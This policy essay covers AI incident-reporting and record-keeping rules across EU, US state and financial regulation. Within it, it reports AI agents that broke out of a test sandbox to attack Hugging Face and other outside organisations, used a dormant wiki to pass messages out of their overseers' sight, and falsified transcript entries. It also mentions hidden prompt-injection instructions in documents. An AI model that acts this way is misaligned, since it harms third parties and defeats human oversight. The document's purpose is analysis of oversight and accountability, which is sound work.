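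The objection is more convincing about who has to report. Each provider reports only on its own system, and only once it thinks that system was a likely cause. If every provider in a chain blames another's system in good faith, the incident might go unreported. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could notice that two reports concern the same event, but Article 73 does not require the reports to share an identifier. The draft also lacks a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents, which Fernández Ashman and colleagues ask for.

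### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most powerful ones, to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading Western developers other than Meta have signed, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

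The Code requires much more explanation than Article 73 does. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists nine items that signatories must report to the best of their knowledge. The initial report must include the first seven: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The other two are a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. The root-cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

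The initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company must keep its documentation for at least five years, but it is unclear whether "documentation" includes every transcript. The company must describe the evidence in its report but does not have to hand it over. A root-cause analysis also depends on what the developer can see. If a bank's agents run on a rented model, the model's developer may have the prompts but not the payroll database or the scoring firm's reply.

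Misbehaviour without proven harm has no clear reporting deadline. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages for two months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission later said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. Outside researchers had discovered the agents' activity, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed, and a duty to report incidents does little if the company doesn't know about them.

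### California and New York

In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define these incidents identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

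SB 53 requires the developer to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days but does not require it to notify the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Arnold and Llerena say the required reports contain little more than a date and a brief summary.

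| Duty | First report due | What the company must explain | Underlying logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | No list of contents, but the provider must investigate | Authorities can request them |
| Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Chain of events, followed by a root-cause analysis | The report describes the evidence; the company keeps its documentation for five years |
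| SB 53 | 15 days | Little more than a brief summary | Not part of the report |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Little more than a brief summary | Not part of the report |

Even a faithful report under either state law might show only the order of events. Arnold and Llerena list what the public still needed to know about the Hugging Face incident a few days after OpenAI disclosed it, including the agents' prompts and incentives, how hard the test environment was to escape, and whether similar incidents had happened before. They want authorities to have investigative powers because nobody can know in advance which details will matter. To keep costs down, they suggest that a company could first give simple notice, then report thoroughly once it has dealt with the incident.

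### Which duties reached the OpenAI incident

Arnold and Llerena read SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations as applying only to those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. On that reading, it doesn't cover ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, because ExploitGym tested hacking ability. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the narrower reading follows the wording better. Arnold and Llerena still think the incident arguably falls outside the law, mainly because limited financial damage and no injuries are weak evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

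They were also unsure in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The August investigation by Wijk and colleagues made this more plausible, since it found that agents had falsified some transcript entries. No reporting law had required that investigation, and New York's law was not yet in force. A company may need to study its transcripts closely to find out whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require companies to have the information that reports should produce before they report.

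Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules. Article 55 covers models already on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. Article 73 did not apply either, because the agents were not high-risk systems.

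This argument is strong for the research model, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, its role in the attack was not pre-market testing, and OpenAI would need another reason for not reporting it. A separate exemption in Article 2(6) is less likely to help, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limits it to models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A company that sells models would have difficulty showing this, especially since OpenAI's first public statement called the research model "pre-release".

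OpenAI has signed the Code, whose duties cover a model's whole lifecycle, according to act legal. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities it exempts. Even if the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches had applied, it might not have produced earlier notice, since OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, a day after its staff found the stolen credentials. But the Code would have required OpenAI to give a regulator a root-cause analysis.

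### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission is now testing how far the Act reaches. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

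*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. If the Commission opens proceedings, it can investigate suspected breaches of the Act and impose fines of up to 3% of annual sales. It could find a breach without establishing why the agents attacked.

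### Independent investigations

METR published a proposal for handling AI incidents on 28 July 2026, the day before OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had documented 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

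An investigation of this kind would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then examine the origins of the behaviour in training, including whether particular training runs rewarded it and whether it appeared suddenly, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

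METR says that to answer these questions, investigators need full transcripts or the environments in which the agents acted, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models themselves. They should also be able to search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had the transcripts but could not run the research model or study its training.

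The replays support METR's demand for access to models, since transcripts alone were misleading about why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders. But the full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings first. METR also has an interest in the proposal because investigating incidents is part of its work. Under a voluntary scheme, a company can still decide whom to invite and what to show them.

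Küsters argues for a public body, noting that independent accident investigators in aviation cover test flights as well as certified operations. An equivalent for AI would be able to investigate incidents whether or not the model had reached the market. Aviation also offers a partial answer to companies' fear of disclosure. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that EU rules on reporting aviation incidents remove identifying details and give those who report incidents protection from punishment.

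### Reporting the whole trajectory

Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report should contain after someone attacks or compromises an AI agent. They argue that a conventional AI incident may involve only one input and one output, whereas an agent reaches a harmful state through a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and exchanges with other agents. A report should therefore describe the whole series.

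The record behind such a report would include message histories, all the reasoning text, the agent's context, its reads from and writes to memory, and the origin of any external data. It would also show which tools the agent could have used and which it did use, and how much autonomy it was meant to have and actually had. For chains of agents, it would add the messages between agents, the identity and permissions behind each tool call, who delegated each task, and which components trusted one another. Investigators could use this record to answer most questions about the order of events, authority, context and recorded reasoning. To find the cause, they would still need to run a replay, using the record as its material.

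The AI Act requires much less. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even its six-month minimum retention period may end before anyone notices a slow attack. Article 73 applies only when harm occurs, so a company need not report a compromised agent if no harm follows. The harm requirement alone would exclude a vulnerability such as EchoLeak.

Fuller reports also carry risks. An attacker could cause an incident to make a competitor disclose confidential information, and a compromised agent could tamper with its logs. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses, and suggest giving courts and investigators more detail than the public. For standard reports, they prefer fixed categories to free text because categories reveal less. Categories would make incidents easier to count but harder to explain, since a category such as "incorrect tool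 argument" would not show that an agent had confused net with gross pay.

Their list of elements is preliminary and untested on a real incident. They designed it for attacks on agents but think the description of the agent could also be used when an agent itself causes the harm. They leave open how to make every component of a system keep the necessary records, and how to document an incident that arises from interactions between agents that each worked as expected.

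## Record-keeping rules for financial firms

Financial firms must keep records of their ordinary business for years, whereas incident-reporting duties begin only when something has gone wrong. The rules for trading firms are mainly meant to establish who ordered which trade, when, and on what terms. US credit law also requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit.

### Orders and communications in the US

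Two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) record-keeping rules apply to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3 lists the records they must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets out how they must preserve them.

Rule 17a-3, in eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a memorandum of each brokerage order "and of any other instruction" to buy or sell a security, even if no trade follows. The memorandum shows the terms of the order, any changes, the account, the price, and when the firm received the order and sent it for execution. It also identifies the representative responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer. If an electronic system creates the memorandum and has no field for the other person who entered or accepted the order, the firm may leave the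 name out but must be able to supply it separately. The firm must mark orders placed at its own discretion. The memorandum need not give the reason for a trade or identify any software that chose it.

Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires firms to keep these memoranda for at least three years and the daily record of all trades for at least six. Firms must also keep, for three years, all communications sent or received that relate to their "business as such", including internal memoranda. The same period applies to powers of attorney and other evidence that a customer gave the firm discretion over an account. This evidence shows that the firm, at the top of the chain, had authority to trade for the customer, but it does not show what the firm allowed its AI agents to do.

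Broker-dealers that kept electronic records once had to store them in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* explains that they may now keep a full audit trail instead. A firm that does so can edit a record but must log every change and deletion, along with the date and time, the individual responsible where applicable, and enough information to re-create the original. With either option, the system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, and the firm must be ready to give regulators any record immediately.

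These requirements for integrity and access are much stricter than the AI Act's, but they protect only what reaches the archive.

One provision of Rule 17a-4 nearly provides for replay. A firm may reproduce its reports on unusual activity in customer accounts on request instead of storing them. If it has since changed its computer system, it must explain each change that affected the reports or, if it can no longer reproduce them, supply the parameters it used. The provision covers only these reports, and only for 18 months. A similar duty for agents would require a firm to say which model and prompt it had been running.

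### Algorithm identifiers in the EU

EU rules require investment firms to identify the algorithm behind a trade. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, and its companion regulation MiFIR, firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. The records must let regulators reconstruct each key stage of processing a transaction. Firms must record every client order and every initial "decision to deal", including a code for the trader or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

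Firms also report their transactions to the national regulator, normally by the end of the next working day. Field 57 of the report identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one that decided how to execute the trade. The firm must give each algorithm an identifier that is unique to a set of code or a trading strategy, use it consistently and never reassign it. An AI agent that chooses trades would presumably need such an identifier.

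The code helps identify the agent but contains little information about the decision. Field 57 has room for only one person or algorithm, so if three agents contributed to a decision, the report omits two of them. Firms fill in the field only when they trade for themselves or for a client who has given them discretion. If a customer's own agent picks the trade, the broker's report identifies the customer and not the agent. The code might also stay the same when the agent changes. For example, a firm that rents a model could keep the same trading strategy and software while the model's developer replaces the model.

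A separate standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, partly fills this gap. It requires firms to record when they made each material change to their trading software, who made and approved it, and what it was. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order sent to a trading venue, so that they can cancel orders in an emergency. But a firm can record only the changes it knows about, and it is unclear whether rewording an agent's system prompt counts as a material change to software.

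RTS 6 requires more detailed order records from high-frequency traders, which must store every order in a prescribed format for five years. A language model that takes several seconds to respond is unlikely to qualify as a high-frequency trader, though the broker that executes its orders might.

MiFID II also requires firms to record telephone calls and electronic communications that relate to client orders or to trades for the firm's own account, even if no trade results. Clients can ask for these records, so they have better access than the applicant in the loan case has under the AI Act. However, the duty covers communications on equipment that the firm provides to an employee or contractor, or allows them to use. The drafters evidently had people in mind, so an exchange between two agents on a server does not clearly fit.

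### What regulators have said about agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokerage firms, has said the most about agents. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its December 2025 annual oversight report, warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when, but FINRA did not make these steps rules.

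*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists the types of agent that firms were beginning to explore, including agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades. The post states that it creates no new requirements. FINRA's next annual report, of 7 December 2026, again warned of "limited auditability". *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggested detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut agents down. It also suggested keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, which would leave a firm with no agent trades to explain.

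A panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology vendors said that the SEC and FINRA had no record-retention rules specific to AI as of August 2026, but that existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work (PYMNTS, *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms*, 2026). Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that SEC examiners will scrutinise "super intelligence threats", among other subjects, over the following year.

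In April 2026, US banking regulators revised their main guidance on the risks of using models and excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), a study by practitioners who deployed agents in consumer finance. Banks must instead manage the risks of these systems under their general practices.

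In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's securities regulators, said it expected firms to document how they use AI, including decision-making processes, data sources, algorithms and later modifications. This documentation comes closer to explaining a decision than an order record does, but it covers a firm's use of AI in general. A firm could produce all of it without keeping the transcript behind any particular trade.

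### Whether agents' messages are communications

US firms that use agents must decide whether prompts, outputs and messages between agents are "communications" under Rule 17a-4. If they are, broker-dealers must keep those related to their business for three years. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, set out arguments on both sides and conclude that neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled the question.

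One argument against keeping prompts is that they are commands to a computer rather than communications between people. They resemble search queries or spreadsheet instructions, which firms do not normally archive as correspondence. Another is that many prompts do not concern the firm's "business as such". For example, a compliance officer who asks a chatbot to draft an internal procedure is not trading securities. The rule also explicitly mentions internal memoranda, which could mean that it excludes other one-sided messages.

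The second argument became harder to make in February 2026, when the court in *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management* rejected a brokerage firm's claims that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and that some employees' text messages did not relate to its securities business. But those messages were between people, so the ruling does not settle whether a prompt is a communication.

In favor of requiring firms to keep AI prompts and responses, Diamond and Sheridan note that FINRA already holds firms responsible for AI-generated communications with the public and expects them to keep records of these. Prompts and responses also look like correspondence and would help a regulator see how a firm reached a decision. If firms could discard them, staff could hide shortcuts by taking them in a chatbot. The argument that a prompt to an outside AI service is an indirect communication with the provider's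 employees is weak, because the same reasoning would make a calculation in an online spreadsheet a communication with the software company.

Diamond and Sheridan mostly discuss people using chatbots, but Rule 17a-4 could also cover messages between agents. It covers communications sent and received "by the member, broker or dealer", and a firm can send a message without any employee typing it. This wording weakens the argument that communication requires two people, which at first seems stronger when both sides are agents. If one company's agent messages another company's agent about a trade, it is hard to see why the lack of a human author should excuse a broker-dealer from keeping the message. Messages between two agents inside one firm are less clear, because they could count as internal communications or as one program passing data to another.

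A firm may have to record some of these messages even if they don't count as communications. Rule 17a-3 requires a memorandum of any instruction to buy or sell a security, and its text includes instructions between partners and employees. AI agents are neither, but the word "include" does not limit the rule to those groups. If one of a broker-dealer's agents tells another to buy 500 shares, the firm should probably record the instruction, whether or not it treats messages between agents as communications. A message that only recommends the shares is not an instruction, so whether the firm must record it depends on the disputed rule about communications.

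In practice, many firms seem to accept the uncertainty. In *AI compliance*, a podcast by the law firm Reed Smith, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) say that firms clearly have to capture customers' conversations with a chatbot, but that lawyers find it much harder to insist on this for internal agents. They say some clients keep internal AI exchanges in their ordinary office software for longer than usual, without moving them to a protected archive. This preserves evidence, but without the safeguards of Rule 17a-4. One of the speakers works for Smarsh, which sells archiving software.

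Diamond and Sheridan think large penalties are unlikely under the SEC's current leadership, because Commissioner Hester Peirce has criticised the agency's earlier campaign against firms whose staff used unrecorded messaging apps. They warn that a later administration could take a stricter view. By then, a firm that had not kept its agents' messages could not recover them.

### One trade through the rules

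In a hypothetical case, an asset manager uses two AI agents. Its research agent reads a manufacturer's quarterly report, mistakes the one-off gain from selling a factory for regular profit, and recommends the shares. Its portfolio agent, which manages a client's account with full discretion, decides to buy 20,000 shares. It instructs a broker's execution agent to pay no more than $50 a share, and that agent splits the purchase into 40 smaller orders. The price then falls, and the client asks why the manager bought the shares.

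In the US, Rule 17a-3 applies to the broker but not to the manager, which is an investment adviser. A separate SEC rule requires advisers to keep a memorandum of each order for five years, identifying the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. Since no person did either here, the manager would probably enter the name of the employee responsible for the account, who may never have seen the recommendation. Advisers must also keep written communications they send or receive about recommendations, advice and orders.

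| Link in the chain | Required record in the US | Required record in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent recommends the shares to portfolio agent | Disputed, and doubtful inside one firm | None that clearly applies |
| Portfolio agent decides to buy | No separate record of the decision, only of the order | Yes, with a code for one responsible person or algorithm |
| Portfolio agent instructs the broker's execution agent | Yes, at both firms | Yes, at both firms |
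| Execution agent sends 40 orders to the market | Yes, at the broker | Yes, and the broker's transaction report identifies the execution algorithm |
| What each agent read and how it reasoned | None that clearly applies | None that clearly applies |

The firms would have good evidence of the order and its execution. Rules on clocks and on linking orders across firms also help regulators follow the 40 orders through the market. But the mistake happened at the first link in the chain, and it isn't clear that either firm has to keep a record of that link. In the EU, the manager's records could show which algorithm decided to buy. An investigator could then ask for that agent's transcript, if the manager had kept it, and look for the recommendation in it.

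The record would be better if another company had run the research agent. The recommendation would then be a written communication that the manager received from outside, which the advisers' rule covers much more clearly than an internal one. Unlike Rule 17a-4, the advisers' rule does not expressly mention internal memoranda, so a manager that runs its own research agent may have to keep less evidence of what the agent said.

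Even if the firm kept the recommendation, it might not reveal the mistake. If it contained only "buy, profits up 30%", the investigator would still need the quarterly report and the research agent's transcript to learn that the 30% included the gain from selling a factory.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Unlike these trading rules, US credit law requires firms to give reasons for a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

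In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders using AI that they could tick reasons on Regulation B's sample form only if those reasons were specific and accurate. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with many other documents. But Guda and colleagues point out that the duty to give such reasons comes from Regulation B itself, and that the 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

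If US law applied to the refused loan, the bank could not lawfully give the low score of 41 as its reason, so it would have to ask the scoring firm which factors had lowered the score. Regulation B therefore gives the bank a reason to demand information from another company in the chain, which an ordinary logging duty does not. The scoring firm could answer with a short list of factors and would not have to reveal its model or its agent's transcript.

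If the scoring firm said that income was the main factor, the bank could write "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", one of the reasons on the sample form. This would be truthful in the sense the commentary requires, because the scoring agent considered the applicant's income and marked them down for it. It would also mislead the applicant, who earns €4,200 and would naturally conclude that this was too little. "Unable to verify income", another reason on the form, would be false, since the income-checking agent had reported a figure and the bank had treated it as verified.

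So when an outside agent supplies the error, a lender can still give a truthful reason, but only for its own decision. Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the notice gave the €2,400 figure, the applicant would see the mistake immediately, but the regulation does not require the notice to include it.

A principal reason is also not necessarily a cause in the sense of the five questions. The commentary lets lenders choose reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. This comparison finds the applicant's weakest factors without testing whether correcting one of them would have changed the decision. Income could therefore be the principal reason even if the correct figure would still have left the score too low.

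The bank's stated reason would be wrong if the chain acted on something the bank doesn't know about. Guda and colleagues describe hidden instructions in a document that change the outcome without appearing among the stated factors. The bank would then send an inaccurate notice in good faith. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, including electronic ones, if the lender had reasonable procedures to avoid them and corrects them once it discovers them. To discover an error like this, the bank would need records of what the agents read.

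Regulation B requires some of those records. A lender must keep the application, and any other written or recorded information used in evaluating it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of its decision. The bank would have to keep both the application stating €4,200 and the reply giving €2,400, so anyone comparing them would see the discrepancy. The duty does not cover the income-checking firm's transcript, which would show where the €2,400 figure came from.

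If the income-checking firm counts as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bank must name it in the notice and tell the applicant about the right to dispute inaccurate information. The applicant could then have the income figure corrected without learning why the agent got it wrong.

### Agents in a consumer-credit business

Guda and colleagues report using agents to automate identity and customer checks for a US consumer credit product. One agent coordinated four others, which verified documents, retrieved credit data and worked out which further checks the company's policies required. The old process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days for each. The agents resolved roughly four in five cases on the same day and sent the rest to human reviewers.

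At first, the system logged its tool calls well enough for engineers to find bugs, but the logs lacked the case number the company used for its decision. An auditor who started from a refused applicant could not reliably find the documents and checks behind the refusal. The company fixed this by including the case number in every tool call, which required engineers to change and retest every existing tool. Internal auditors could then retrieve the whole series of calls for any case. Guda and colleagues conclude that firms should design tools for auditing from the start, and that the messages between agents matter more as evidence than the individual calls to a model.

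A second failure shows why the records need to include context. The compliance team had dropped an extra check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agents kept running it because a reviewer had not yet approved the new policy document for their use. Internal auditors noticed the unnecessary checks, which the system's own monitoring had not detected. The company's later records included the version of each policy document that an agent retrieved, so an investigator could tell whether an agent had ignored the policy or correctly followed an outdated one.

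This evidence comes from one deployment at an unnamed company. The audit records are confidential, so readers have only the practitioners' account of them. The published software is a separate implementation that runs on synthetic data, and none of the reported results came from it. The practitioners' description of the linkage problem is still credible because it describes a specific failure in their own system.

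Some of the study's legal claims are too strong. It calls guardrails on agents a "required supervisory consideration" under FINRA's 2026 report, but FINRA says only that firms "may wish to consider" such measures. It also says US credit law requires a traceable decision-maker, but the law requires accurate reasons, which a lender might be able to give without identifying which of its agents made the decision.

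Guda and colleagues also designed a check that runs before the system issues a decision and sends any case with incomplete records to a person. They prove that the check works if every tool call and model call passes through the controlled route, the log records all the necessary fields, and nobody can alter the log. The published algorithm logs fingerprints of each tool's inputs and outputs, which can confirm that a stored document is unaltered but cannot recover a missing one.

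They acknowledge that a complete record can still contain a wrong decision. With such a system, the bank could have shown that the €2,400 came from the income-checking firm and that the bank's own agents had followed the current policy. The case would have passed the check, and the bank would still have had to ask that firm where it got the figure.

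## Rebuilding market events across firms

US regulators can trace the asset manager's 40 orders through the market today because they struggled to trace orders after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That day, share indices that had already lost about 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, with some shares selling for a penny and others for $100,000. Much of this trading was automated, and the systems belonged to many competing firms, so the crash is a useful precedent for incidents involving agents at different companies.

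### Nearly five months

The steepest fall began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. These traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), so the CFTC could get a single record of every trade and the accounts behind it. Share trading was harder to reconstruct because it took place on about ten exchanges and dozens of private venues. SEC staff had to combine trade and order records from separate sources to see how many buyers had remained at each price. They also had to ask firms why their systems had stopped trading.

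The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out on 18 May. The full report followed on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes several sources of trading data that the SEC already had, none of which covered the whole market. Brokers answered requests through a system called electronic blue sheets, which showed completed trades but no changed or cancelled orders. One audit trail followed orders in shares, and another covered options. To combine such sources, regulators had to translate them into one format and then find fields they had in common. When sources shared no fields, or only fields too coarse to identify a particular order, staff had to link the records by hand.

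Timestamps could not reliably show the order of events across firms. As late as 2016, FINRA allowed brokers' clocks to be off by up to a second. At the worst point of the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders alone were trading nearly 2,000 E-Mini contracts a second. Nanex, a company that sells market data, found that quotes from the New York Stock Exchange had waited in a queue that afternoon and were timestamped only when they left it, so old quotes looked current.

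### Following an order from firm to firm

In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders in US shares and options. They told the SEC that it was fully working in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

The exchanges, FINRA and their member brokers report to the CAT whenever they receive or create an order, send it on, change it, cancel it or execute it. Suppose the asset manager's broker sends one of its 40 smaller orders to a second broker, which passes it to an exchange. The first broker reports the order it received from the manager and the smaller order it sent, including a number for the latter. The second broker reports receiving an order with that number and sending it to the exchange under a number that the exchange also reports. The database matches each sending report to its receiving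 report and gives the linked events a single identifier, so no firm has to know the whole route. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain", and it also works when a broker splits an order or combines several.

Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade, and the operator sends them a first list of errors by noon. They have until the third day to submit corrections, and regulators get the corrected, linked data by the sixth. A firm therefore learns within days if its records do not match another firm's, while it can still correct them.

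Only authorised staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may use the data, and only for regulatory work. They can search by a coded customer number to see whether one customer traded through several brokers. The CAT no longer contains names, so to identify the customer they must ask a broker.

An investigator using the CAT would not see the research agent's recommendation or the portfolio agent's decision to buy, because the trail starts with the broker. It also leaves out futures. If the Flash Crash happened again, the CAT would contain the trading in shares, but regulators would have to get the E-Mini records from CME and combine the two sets of records themselves.

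The sender and the receiver of an order normally both report it, so each report can be checked against the other. Trading firms want to drop some of these duplicates, and in January 2026 the SEC let senders stop reporting instructions built into a connection, which only the receiver now has to report. For example, a broker can set up a connection to an exchange so that the exchange never forwards its orders elsewhere. The setting applies to every order sent through that connection but usually appears in none of the messages, and the SEC found that senders often had no record of it in their books. An agent's system prompt creates a similar problem, since it governs every message the agent sends without appearing in any of them.

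### How accurate the clocks must be

The EU has no equivalent of the CAT, but its clock rules are stricter. The table compares the largest clock errors the CAT's plan allows with those RTS 25, the technical standard the EU adopted in 2016, allows.

| Clock | US, under the CAT plan | EU, under RTS 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange or other trading venue | 100 microseconds | 100 microseconds for the fastest venues, 1 millisecond for others |
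| High-frequency trader | 50 milliseconds | 100 microseconds |
| Other electronic trading by firms | 50 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Manual or voice trading | 1 second | 1 second |

A 2024 amendment to MiFIR extended the EU's duty to synchronize clocks to more kinds of firm, including dealers that trade with clients outside an exchange. The US limits are likely to stay about the same. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that a rule the SEC proposed in November would allow most clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, and clocks for manual orders by up to one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for three years.

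If one US broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, the clocks differ by a tenth of a second. The second broker may then seem to have received an order before the first one sent it. Investigators can correct the sequence by matching order numbers, because an order must leave one firm before it reaches the next. Order numbers don't help with two unrelated orders at different firms, so an investigator may be unable to tell which trader acted first.

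This part of the problem is much easier for chains of agents. An agent usually takes seconds to act, so even the looser US limit would be enough in most cases. In the Hugging Face incident, the problem was that the transcripts gave no times for individual actions.

### Disputes over cost, privacy and control

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $56 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. The CAT's designers had planned for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and it took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The budget fell to about $156 million for 2026, partly because the SEC relaxed linking and storage requirements, for example by letting the operator delete data after three years.

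The CAT was originally also meant to collect customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC dropped these in 2020, stopped requiring the names and addresses of US individuals in 2025, and in January 2026 let the exchanges delete the customer details they already held. In a letter that February, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) still listed personal data, cybersecurity and funding as concerns. The American Securities Association, which has led the industry's opposition, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

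Regulators lose some time under the compromise because they have to ask brokers for names, but they keep most of their ability to follow a customer from one broker to another. The compromise works less well for foreigners, who may end up with several customer numbers if they give different brokers different identity documents.

The courts have dealt mainly with who pays for the CAT. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court invalidated the funding plan in July 2025, after a challenge by Citadel Securities and a trade group. The court objected that the SEC had let the exchanges pass their whole share of the cost to brokers without properly considering the effects. It suspended its decision so that the SEC could do an economic analysis. Under the plan the SEC approved in March 2026, the exchanges and FINRA pay a third,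 buyers' brokers a third and sellers' brokers a third. The exchanges may not introduce a new fee that passes their share directly to members, and brokers' payments end in March 2028. Opponents have challenged this plan too. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. In February the judge extended a pause in that case until July 2026.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would send it substantially the same data as now. Many of them support the change, as does the brokers' association SIFMA. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA complains of insular decisions and cost overruns under the current system. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027, so the exchanges still run the CAT.

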